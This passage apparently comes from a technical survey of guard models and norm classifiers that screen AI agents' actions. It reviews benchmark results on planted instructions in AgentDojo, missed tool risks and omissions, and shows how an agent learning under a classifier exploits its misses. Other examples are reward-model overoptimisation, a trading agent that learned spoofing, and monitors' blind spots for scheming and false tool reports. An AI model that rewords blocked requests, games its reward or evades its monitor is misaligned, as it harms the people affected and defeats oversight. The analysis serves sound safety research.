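The models' actions also depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. Across the three wordings tested, the share of runs without a forbidden call varied by 21 percentage points for the steadiest model and by 57 for the least steady. Rewriting a paragraph of an agent's instructions can therefore change how often the agent does something its guard has to catch.

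### Who gave the order

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran Llama Guard 3 on two collections with nearly the same rate of false alarms:

| | Curated set | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 85% | 54% |
| Acceptable items flagged | 9% | 10% |

The tool-call format doesn't explain this result. The 60 items in the curated set are tool calls written out as text, while the 132 AgentDojo items are plain-English instructions, which should suit a chat guard better.

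The kind of violation is a more likely cause. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks, and somebody has planted instructions in the material it reads. Ray counted the 97 real user tasks as acceptable and the 35 planted instructions as violations. A planted instruction might be to send a payment or forward a file, which would be proper if the user had asked for it. It is a violation because of who gave the order, which the bare sentence often omits, the same problem as with "I take money."

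The samples are small. The 54% is 19 of 35 violations flagged. The percentages for the curated set are consistent with 23 of 27, and if those are the counts, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 50 points.

Ray then tested what happens when the judge does know who gave the order. He built 123 pairs in which the tool call and the instruction are identical to the letter, but in one version the instruction comes from the user and in the other from a tool's output. The measure is rank accuracy:

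$$P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{ok}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{bad}} = s_{\text{ok}}),$$

where $s_{\text{bad}}$ and $s_{\text{ok}}$ are the risk scores of the unauthorised and the authorised version. It works like AUROC, except that it compares only the two members of a pair. A judge that saw the action alone would get exactly 50%.

A general model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 50.0%, one with 3 billion scored 56.1%, and one with 7 billion scored 96.7%. The 3-billion model gave both versions the same score in 108 of the 123 pairs, even though its input included the deciding fact. Supplying the context is therefore necessary but not always enough. Real trajectories are also harder than these pairs, because the pairs explicitly state the source of each instruction.

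A judge's performance on fixed items also poorly predicted how useful it was at screening a running agent's actions. Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 81.3% on the 132 AgentDojo items. Ray then let it block the tool calls of an agent doing the banking tasks. At the strictest of three thresholds, it blocked 35% of all calls, but the number of episodes where a planted instruction succeeded fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could be chance. The agent's task completion rate dropped from 41% to 33%.

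### Risks that depend on the tool

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, used only trajectories and varied the kind of harm. In pairs from the benchmark HAICOSYSTEM, the scenario and tools are the same, but one record contains harmful content. In pairs from TraceSafe, a benchmark of tool-calling records, the messages and the final action are identical. The unsafe version differs only in that the description of the tool the agent calls lacks some information, so the agent uses the tool without knowing enough about it.

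Three guards each ranked the harmful-content pairs correctly more than 70% of the time, but ranked the tool pairs correctly 50% of the time or less. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of harm, although the tool pairs are harder by design because the two versions in each pair differ so little.

The difference is detectable inside a language model, however. As a model reads a record, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. Jiao and Anderson averaged these lists for the unsafe records and for the safe ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They ranked the records in other pairs by how far each lay along that direction. Rank accuracy on the tool pairs rose to 94% inside the guards and 98% inside general models. When they removed the same information from a tool that the agent never called, accuracy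 fell back to near chance, as it should.

So safe and unsafe tool use differ in the guards' internal representations, but the guards' answers do not reflect this difference. The direction for unsafe tool use is almost at right angles to the one for harmful content, which would explain why training to detect harmful content helps so little with tool use. Finding these directions requires labelled pairs, so the method cannot be used for a new kind of harm without labels for it.

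### A trained guard on unfamiliar records

Jiao and Anderson turned this into a guard of their own, called TACIT. In its simplest form it leaves the language model unchanged and computes

$$s(\tau) = \sigma\big(u^{\top} x(\tau) + c\big),$$

where $x(\tau)$ is the model's internal state after reading the trajectory $\tau$, the weights $u$ and the constant $c$ come from labelled trajectories, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A refined version combines several layers.

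They compared it with existing guards on six benchmarks. The scores below are macro-F1, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for safe records and the F1 for unsafe ones. A guard that calls every record safe scores 33 if half the records are safe. The two TACIT rows are for the refined version on a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Guard | R-Judge | TraceSafe | ATBench | ASSEBench | OpenAgentSafety | AgentDojo | Mean |
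|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 32.2 | 34.7 | 36.8 | 43.6 | 38.2 | 44.9 | 38.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.3 | 48.6 | 38.9 | 60.6 | 35.9 | 62.5 | 52.2 |
| AgentDoG | 92.7 | 44.7 | 63.3 | 81.4 | 43.3 | 48.2 | 62.3 |
| TACIT, trained on part of every benchmark | 97.0 | 86.5 | 94.5 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| TACIT, tested benchmark left out of training | 89.4 | 48.3 | 58.7 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 56.2 | 65.7 |

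AgentDoG did very well in its makers' tests, but it gets 92.7 on R-Judge and only 44.7 on TraceSafe. Training a guard on tool-using agents evidently doesn't prepare it for all of them. Jiao and Anderson's score of 63.3 on ATBench is also puzzling, because Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.8% there, and the two measures should give nearly the same number on a balanced set. The two papers report similar scores on R-Judge, so Jiao and Anderson probably didn't make a general mistake in running the guard. They may have used a different release of ATBench.

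The last two rows are the best measurement of distribution shift here, because the underlying model and the method stay the same and only the training data change. When the training data include other records from the same benchmark, the mean is 86.2. Without them it is 65.7. On TraceSafe the loss is 38 points, and on R-Judge only 8. (The test records are not quite the same in the two rows, but the existing guards' means moved by less than 3 points between the two tests.)

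Even this comparison cannot separate the effect of the records' format from that of the kind of harm, because the benchmarks differ in both. But it shows how misleading a single benchmark can be. A developer who tested either AgentDoG or TACIT only on R-Judge would expect about nine in ten verdicts to be right.

### Duties left undone

While all these tests mainly cover what agents do, *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what they fail to do. In one case, a coding agent had to add a "Remember me" option to the login of a backup program. The agent wrote the feature and stopped after the tests passed. It never added a check on the server to reject expired sessions, so an old login could keep working long after it should have expired.

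Feng and colleagues call such a missing step an unfulfilled obligation. They examined coding agents whose finished programs worked, and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to classify the security failures. With GLM-5.3 as the agent, 56.9% of runs left an obligation unfulfilled and 30.0% contained a forbidden action. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the figures were 45.6% and 33.5%. Another labeller might have split the cases differently, because some failures can be described as either an act ("wrote a login that never expires") or an omission ("did not add an expiry check").

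Omissions are particularly difficult for a norm classifier in an agent's loop, because an agent that forgets an expiry check proposes no command for the classifier to score. The training judgments include some omissions, such as Goofus leaving his chores for his sister, but in those cases a person had already noticed the omission and written it down.

To test guards on this, Feng and colleagues collected 240 records of real coding agents. Half of them leave nothing undone, and the other half leave 339 obligations between them. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the labels and two experienced engineers corrected them. The engineers agreed on the complete list for 82.2% of the records before they discussed the rest. Each model then had to list whatever was missing:

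| Model | Obligations found | Lists something when obligations remain | Lists something when none remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.0% | 93.3% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.8% | 90.8% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.3% | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 5.6% | 29.2% | 16.7% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, 4 billion | 1.8% | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.5% | 85.8% | 10.8% |

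The existing guards score lowest, but the test puts them at a disadvantage. Llama Guard was trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" with a category, not to list missing steps, so its score of zero may reflect the required answer format as much as its judgment. A fairer test would also have counted how often each guard labelled the incomplete records unsafe. The result for AgentDoG 1.5, a successor to the guard that Liu and colleagues built, is more surprising because the original guard's categories explicitly include failing to act when necessary.

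The strong general models usually notice that something is missing but find only half of it. On average, five of them found 42.8% of obligations when the earliest arose at most four steps before the end, and 25.5% when it arose more than sixteen steps before. They found 58.3% in records with a single obligation and 23.6% in those with five. Longer tasks probably leave more undone, so the effects of distance and number may overlap. Condensing a long record before judging it might help with the effect of distance.

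Feng and colleagues trained their own model, ObligationGuard, from Qwen3-8B on 40,000 artificial records, having chosen in advance which steps would be missing. After training, the share of obligations it found rose from 15.3% to 57.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote those records, drafted the test labels and judged whether each answer matched a label, so some of the gain may come from learning what GPT-5.6 Sol tends to label an obligation. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the 400 matching decisions they checked.

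The trained guard also helped in a practical test that did not rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the results. Feng and colleagues gave the guard's list to a coding agent when it first tried to finish each of 186 tasks with security tests. Without help, 12 of the agent's programs both worked and passed the security tests. A plain reminder to recheck for safety problems raised the number to 15, and ObligationGuard's list raised it to 28. Even with the list, the other 158 programs failed at least one of the tests.

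## Why can errors grow when the agent learns under the classifier?

Tests of guard models measure errors on a fixed set of records, where a verdict doesn't affect what the agent does next. In training, verdicts affect which acts can earn the agent reward. If the program blocks every act the classifier flags, the only harmful acts the agent still performs are ones the classifier missed. If some of those acts earn reward, the agent learns to perform them more often. The classifier's mistakes then affect a growing share of what the agent does, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

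### One missed act in a hundred

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among the same 100 possible acts. Ninety are harmless and earn 1 point each. Ten are harmful and earn 10 points each. The classifier flags nine of the harmful acts and none of the harmless ones, so its detection rate is 90% and its accuracy on the list is 99%. Blocking those nine leaves 91 acts, one of which is harmful.

An agent that picks at random does harm 10% of the time without the classifier and 1.1% of the time (1 in 91) with it. An agent that maximises reward does harm every time without the classifier and still does with it, because the harmful act the classifier misses gives ten times the reward of any other available act. The classifier removes 89% of the random agent's harm but none of the reward-maximising agent's, and a test on the fixed list does not show this difference.

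Learning moves an agent from the first case towards the second. The agents in the adventure games draw their actions at random, with odds that depend on the Q-values. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the Q-value of the missed act and that of the harmless ones, the chance that such an agent picks the missed act is

$$P(\text{missed act}) = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + 90}.$$

| Gap in Q-value | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
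|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the missed act | 1.1% | 8% | 38% | 82% | 97% |

The failure shows up only when someone labels the acts that the agent carries out. A log of the classifier's verdicts would not show it, because the classifier still scores all 100 acts on every turn and still gets 99 of them right.

A detection rate is an average over harmful acts, but the agent needs to find only one that the classifier misses. Suppose the classifier has a 10% chance of missing each harmful act, independently of the others. If ten harmful acts are available in a situation, the chance that it misses at least one is 65%, and with fifty it is 99.5%. With a detection rate of 99%, those figures fall to 10% and 39%. If the verdict depends on how an act is worded, each wording gives the agent another chance, though in practice the errors on different wordings would not be fully independent.

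The argument depends on the missed act earning more points than the harmless ones. If it earned only half a point, the second agent would ignore it. In the adventure games, harmful acts are often rewarded.

### What theory can promise

Learning theory has a standard result for classifiers on unfamiliar data, from Ben-David and colleagues. Let $S$ be the distribution of the training judgments, $T$ the distribution of the acts an agent carries out, and $h$ the classifier. Its error rate on the agent's acts then satisfies

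$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term, $\epsilon_S(h)$, is the error rate on texts like the training judgments. It is about 10% for the ETHICS classifier in the adventure games.

The second term contains a distance between the two distributions. As *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) explains, it depends on how far two classifiers of the same type can disagree in each setting:

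$$d(S,T) = 2\max_{h,h'}\big|P_S(h \neq h') - P_T(h \neq h')\big|.$$

Game commands differ greatly from ETHICS sentences, so two norm classifiers might agree on nearly every ETHICS sentence and disagree on most game commands. Testing them on ETHICS would then not show which one to trust in the games.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of this type could reach on the two kinds of text. Concept shift and missing context both raise it.

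The distance usually makes the bound useless. *Bearing fault diagnosis under varying working condition based on domain adaptation* (2017) describes a common way to estimate it: train a second classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart, and put its error rate $e$ into $2(1-2e)$. ETHICS sentences are easy to tell from game commands, because their length alone is almost enough to separate them. If the second classifier is right 99% of the time, the distance is 1.96, and the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 108% plus $\lambda$. For the bound to guarantee an error rate of 25% or less, even with $\lambda$ at zero, the second classifier would have to be right less than 58% of the time.

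The norm classifier may still do well, since sentence length may have nothing to do with right and wrong, but the bound allows for the worst case. Without labels from the new setting, some allowance of this kind is unavoidable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, shows this with two target problems that can't be told apart using only the training data. A classifier trained only on ETHICS sentences could be used in a game where the coins belong to nobody or in one where every coin has an owner. It would judge "I take money." the same way in both games, so it would be wrong in one of them.

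Learning adds two problems. The bound applies to one fixed $T$, but every policy update produces a new one. The agent's search for reward can also bring about the worst case that the bound allows. In the example with 100 acts, $S$ is the list and $T$ is the trained agent's acts. The classifier disagrees with a perfect judge about only one act, which makes up 1% of the list and 100% of what the agent does. The classifier's error on the list is therefore 1%, and half the distance is 99%. With $\lambda$ at zero, the bound allows an error rate of 100%, which is also the classifier's actual error rate on the agent's acts.

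### Filter, shaping or reward

How far an agent can adapt to the classifier's mistakes depends on where the developer puts the classifier.

| Use | How the verdicts reach the agent | A missed act that pays well |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on a finished agent | They block acts, but the agent no longer learns | May be the agent's first choice from the start, but doesn't spread through learning |
| Policy shaping during training | They change which acts the agent tries | Gains Q-value each time it pays |
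| Term in the reward | They change what the agent earns | Keeps its full reward, and may earn a bonus |

A filter can still let harmful acts through, even though it gives the agent the least room to adapt. An agent that finished training without a classifier has already learned which harmful acts bring high reward. If the filter blocks the act it ranks highest, the agent takes the next best act that passes, which in the example is the harmful act that the classifier misses. An agent built on a language model can also reword a blocked request and try again within the same task, without further training.

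Under policy shaping, the agent learns only from the game's reward and gets no reward for avoiding a flag. But it learns mostly from acts that the classifier let through. These include violations the classifier missed, and the agent comes to favor them more if they earn reward in the game.

A reward term lets the agent learn directly from the classifier's verdicts. If the term penalizes flagged acts, the agent gains by finding a version of the act that the classifier does not flag. If the classifier's score also increases the reward, the agent gains from any act that the classifier overrates, harmful or not. For example, the reward for GG-pos, one of the agents that Al Nahian and colleagues trained in their small games, is the game's reward multiplied by the classifier's score for "normative". Hendrycks and colleagues point out one advantage of a reward term. The agent receives the reward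 after the act, so the judgment behind it can take the consequences into account.

Learning can also cancel out errors if they vary at random. In the superhero game, agents with the classifier in their reward almost always took the peaceful route, while the agent with policy shaping took it less consistently. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to misjudged phrasings, which sometimes moved a peaceful action down the ranking. Training on the reward averages out such errors, but not errors that recur every time, which an agent can learn to exploit.

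The two kinds of error also have different effects when the classifier's verdict is the reward. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019), which studies goal-reaching agents, found that wrongly granted rewards damage learning much more than wrongly withheld ones. An agent can still find another route to the goal after a reward is withheld, but a wrongly granted reward leads it to repeat the mistake. For a norm classifier, a missed harm corresponds to a wrongly granted reward. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes the same problem in robots that learn from a classifier of success, and warns that the only full protection is a set of negative examples that covers every state the robot could reach. A norm classifier trained on a children's comic strip lacks that coverage.

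Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tried both of the uses that involve learning. Spoofing means placing orders on a stock market with the intention of cancelling them, to give other traders a false impression of demand. Byrd trained a detector on 20-step sequences from a simulated market, where its MCC was above 0.99. An agent that learned only from profit discovered spoofing by itself. Byrd then used the detector either to shrink the agent's reward or to rerank its possible actions:

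| Agent | Average detector score | Daily profit | Result for traders who react to the order book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fixed rules | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learns from profit alone | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Detector in the reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Detector reranks the actions | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the guided agents learned to profit without spoofing. But they earned about forty times as much as the honest agent, and the traders whom spoofing hurts lost about fifty times as much. The agents may have found a better honest strategy, or a form of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd measured spoofing only with the detector that had guided the agents, so a low score fits either explanation. He acknowledges that the detector can only inhibit behaviour it recognises.

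### When a learned reward goes too far

The best measurements of this effect come from reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score a chatbot's answers during training. A small calculation shows how a useful score can mislead. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a text generator has three possible answers:

| Answer | How often the generator gives it | True acceptability | Reward model's score |
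|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On the generator's ordinary output, the score has a correlation of 0.88 with true acceptability, so the reward model would pass a standard test. Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Average true acceptability rises from 0.74 at the start to 0.86 at $\beta = 30$, as A replaces B. It then falls to 0.65 at $\beta = 160$ and 0.43 at $\beta = 300$, as C comes to dominate.

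Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found this rise and fall in real language models. Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its labels. The team then optimised a text generator against each small model and tracked the large model's score as the truth. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-$n$ the true gain follows

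$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from the generator's original ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for each reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone entirely at twice that distance, even though the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve with $n$ up to 1,000, and it held up to 60,000. Best-of-$n$ involves no training of the generator at all, so selection alone is enough to produce the effect.

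More labels help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the truth, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. As the number of labelled comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. By that formula, the 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the attainable gain by only about 40%, though the fitted curves also include a constant, so the exact ratio differs. Labelling the optimised model's new answers doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) still found a small amount of over-optimisation after four rounds of relabelling and retraining.

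The decline can also start early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained to answer legal questions using an imperfect reward for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

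Not every imperfect score leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. It ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the top-scoring one does no damage. What matters is whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. (For a norm classifier with a threshold, even a constant error matters.)

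### Safety judges as rewards

Most reward models rate the general quality of an answer. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained on the verdicts of safety judges, which are closer to norm classifiers. The main judge is Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful, and it never confidently flagged one they had labelled harmless. A model in training could exploit such misses.

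They measured missed harm as a share of all answers and as a share of harmful answers, and these two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers in 1,000 and the judge passes 20 of them. After training, the model gives 40 harmful answers in 1,000 and the judge passes 10. Missed harm has fallen from 2% to 1% of all answers but risen from 10% to 25% of harmful answers. The judge's detection rate has therefore dropped from 90% to 75%, although the model has become much safer.

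Lee and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for 300 steps and had a separate guard, Qwen3Guard, label the answers. With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs, while its share rose in most of them. A cruder reward gave 1 point if the probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise. With this reward, the amount of missed harm also rose in both runs, probably because an answer with a 45% probability of harm already earned the full point, so the reward did not push the model to make it safer.

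The falling amounts are reassuring, but they may not apply to an acting agent. A model that refuses every harmful request earns nearly the full reward on those requests, so it gains little by exploiting the judge's mistakes. An agent in a game or an office also has a task, and a harmful act may complete it.

Qwen3Guard's labels may also understate the harm, because safety judges tend to miss the same things. Of the 30 cases Jev missed, another guard also missed 15, when about 3 would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators who checked answers from late in training found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed. Lee and colleagues tried other language models as judges, including frontier models, and none caught more than one of the ten.

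### Agents too weak to find the gaps

No published study appears to have measured this effect for a norm classifier trained on everyday moral judgments. A study would need independent labels of the agent's harmful acts to track how many the classifier misses during training. Hendrycks and colleagues had such labels for their adventure games, but they plotted total harm. That total was lower throughout training, which rules out a large overall increase, but the remaining harm may have shifted towards acts that the classifier misses.

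There is a good argument that training hardly shifted the agents toward acts the classifier missed. An agent can learn to exploit such an act only after trying it. If a single command out of 91 is enough, an agent that picks at random has a 67% chance of finding it within 100 attempts. If the harm takes three particular commands in a row, the chance is only about 2% in 15,000 attempts, which is the number of steps the agents in the adventure games trained for. Hendrycks and colleagues also stopped a run early if it had not scored any points after 5,000 steps. Their command generator stayed fixed during play, so the agent could choose among its proposals but could not learn to phrase a theft so that the classifier would miss it.

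The classifier may therefore have looked safer in those games than it would with a stronger agent. A language model that writes its own commands and plans several steps ahead doesn't have to find the classifier's mistakes by chance. But a more capable agent won't necessarily exploit the classifier more. When Gao and colleagues replaced a generator of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, and the gap between the true score and the reward model's score was nearly the same. The larger generator gave better answers to begin with and had less to gain from the reward model. A capable agent may likewise find a harmless way to finish its task before it finds a harmful one that the classifier misses, provided that the harmless way earns as much reward.

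## Can the system tell when a query is unfamiliar?

An agent would find fewer mistakes to exploit if the classifier could decline to judge queries it has no basis for judging. The classifier in the adventure games could not do this. Out-of-distribution detection adds a second calculation that tests whether an input differs too much from the training data for the verdict to be trusted. These detectors recognise unfamiliar text fairly well, but they are much worse at recognising wrong verdicts, which is what an agent's supervisor needs.

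### Five detectors and what they cost

Suppose the agent sends "I take money." and the classifier produces one number, $z_k$, for each label $k$. It turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The simplest detector flags a query when the highest of these probabilities is low. It needs no extra computation because the classifier already calculates the probabilities. The comic-trained classifier's scores are nearly flat, so this detector would flag almost every command.

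The energy score uses the same numbers before the conversion:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Outputs of 2 and 0 give the same highest probability as outputs of 12 and 10, 88%, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1. Familiar texts tend to produce larger outputs, which means lower energy, so the detector flags queries with high energy. Calculating the energy adds almost no computation, but it only helps if the classifier has at least two outputs. With a single output, the energy is just the classifier's score with the sign reversed.

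A third detector looks inside the model. The developer runs all the training texts through the classifier and records its internal state for each one, a list of numbers $h(x)$. From these lists the developer computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the training texts vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new query is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}.$$

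It measures distance in each direction relative to how much the training texts usually vary in that direction. A gap of 5 is large where they differ by about 1, and small where they differ by about 10. For an internal state of 1,024 numbers, this takes about a million multiplications, while the classifier needs hundreds of millions for each word fragment.

Text likelihood needs a second model, a language model trained to predict the training texts word by word. Its perplexity on a query of $T$ word fragments is

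$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

If the model assigns every fragment a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. A high perplexity means that the wording is improbable under the model. If the language model is about as large as the classifier, running it roughly doubles the computation per query.

The fifth detector is an ensemble of several classifiers trained on the same judgments from different starting points. The program flags a query when their scores disagree. Running five classifiers takes five times as much computation per query as running one.

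### Unfamiliar style and unfamiliar content

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways a text can be unfamiliar. In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label, as when a model trained on film reviews is given restaurant reviews. For a norm classifier, the clipped wording of "I take money." is a shift of this kind. In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label change, as when an action is wrong in a way that no annotator described.

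The scores below come from a comparison of the highest class probability from a RoBERTa classifier with the perplexity of GPT-2 on 14 pairs of datasets. Each score is the AUROC for telling new texts from familiar ones.

| Trained on | New texts | Perplexity | Highest probability | Change in the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Business reviews (Yelp) | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 points |
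| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Sentence pairs from another field (RTE) | 94.6% | 78.7% | −22.6 points |
| Five news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | No right answer available |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | The same kind of review, minimally edited to reverse the verdict | 53.5% | 63.7% | Not given |

Perplexity detected new style better in 11 of 12 pairs, and the highest probability detected new content better in both of the other pairs. But the new content in those two pairs consists of categories the classifier has no label for. That never happens with a norm classifier, because every act is still either acceptable or not. The edited film reviews are closer to its problem, and neither detector does well on them.

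The last column matters more for an agent. Perplexity identifies the Yelp reviews as unfamiliar almost perfectly, yet the classifier is slightly more accurate on them than on the kind of text it was trained for. Perplexity identifies the RTE examples about as well, but accuracy on them falls by 22.6 points. Across all 12 pairs with a new style, the correlation between how detectable the shift was and how far accuracy fell is only about 0.29, which could be chance with so few pairs.

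Repetition can also make likelihood a misleading measure of unfamiliarity. On one set of artificial examples with many repeated words, the AUROC was 4.5%, which means that GPT-2 gave nearly all the new texts a *higher* likelihood than the familiar ones. This matters for agents because they repeat themselves a great deal when they get stuck.

### Almost every command looks new

Game commands are very easy to tell from ETHICS sentences, so a novelty detector that flags only 1% of ETHICS sentences will flag nearly every command the agent sends. Its flags therefore don't help identify which commands are thefts.

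The nearest measurement comes from guard models. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, point out that existing guards have been trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find a new one to test them on. They trained their own guards on about 85,000 labelled chats and held out seven kinds of failure for testing. Three involve tools or code: claiming that a failed tool call succeeded, hiding a tool call, and writing insecure code. The other four are jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user.

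They added each detector's score to the guard's score with a weight, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% of ordinary safe chats. These are the results for guards based on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Monitor | Familiar harm caught | Seven new failures caught, average | The three with tools or code, average | Harmless Swahili chats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 90.8% | 31.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
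| Ensemble of five guards | 90.3% | 29.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 36.3% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 38.1% | 4.3% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 91.1% | 39.2% | 1.2% | 97.8% |
| Guard and a model's own estimate of its uncertainty | 91.2% | 34.0% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

(The paper gives the improvement as 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar harm. Without it, the best combination raises the share caught from 31.3% to 39.2%.)

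Eight points is a real gain, and on a separate family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with detectors matched or beat a guard about 20 times its size that had none. But no monitor is close to useful for tool use. Perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so one false sentence about a failed tool call hardly changes it. The ensemble did no better than a single guard because its five members made nearly the same mistakes.

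The Swahili column is the important one for a norm classifier. It covers ordinary, harmless chats machine-translated into Swahili, and the Mahalanobis detector flags 98.4% of them. Adding 20 Swahili chats to the examples that define what is familiar lowered that rate to 7.6% and left the share of harm caught unchanged.

A developer could likewise add a few harmless game commands to the familiar examples, and the false alarms would probably stop. But none of the harmful test chats were in Swahili, so the experiment can't show whether the detector would still flag a harmful Swahili chat once Swahili had become familiar. Similarly, the detector might miss "take money" after the developer has added "take lamp" and "take rope".

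### New cases in old words

The opposite failure is harder to repair. A morally new case can arrive in ordinary words, like the three steps that put everyone's salary in the staff newsletter. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), a study of software that checks an agent's actions before they run, gives a clearer example. The command `kubectl get secret` retrieves stored credentials from a group of servers. An engineer fixing a fault and an intruder stealing passwords can use exactly the same command, so any detector that reads only the command must give both the same score.

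Similarity to a known case isn't reliable evidence either. Yang tested a memory that finds the most similar earlier action and reuses its verdict. On 98 actions where the verdict depends on intent, it was right about 58% of the time. Restricting it to the closest matches did not help, and its answers did not reach 95% accuracy at any level of similarity. An acceptable action and its harmful counterpart are often each other's nearest neighbours, so a query can be very similar to a labelled example and still need the opposite label.

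The agent's supervisor therefore needs an estimate of whether the verdict is wrong. None of the studies here tested a detector on the queries that an acting agent sends to a norm classifier. The chat experiments come closest, but they test guards on whole conversations written for the benchmark.

### Does 80% confidence mean 80% correct?

A classifier's own confidence would be an adequate estimate of error if it were calibrated. That means that of all the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ verdicts into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence and computes

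$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the share of right verdicts in a group and $\text{conf}$ is its average confidence. Suppose 600 of 1,000 verdicts have 95% confidence and 85% of them are right, while the other 400 have 70% confidence and 75% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The formula treats both gaps alike, but they have different consequences for an agent. Confidence that is too high lets mistakes through, and confidence that is too low sends good verdicts to a reviewer for nothing.

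*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4 points on users' prompts and 11.4 points on models' responses. The same guard's error could vary widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an error of 9.0 points on one set of prompts and 68.1 on another. Most guards gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

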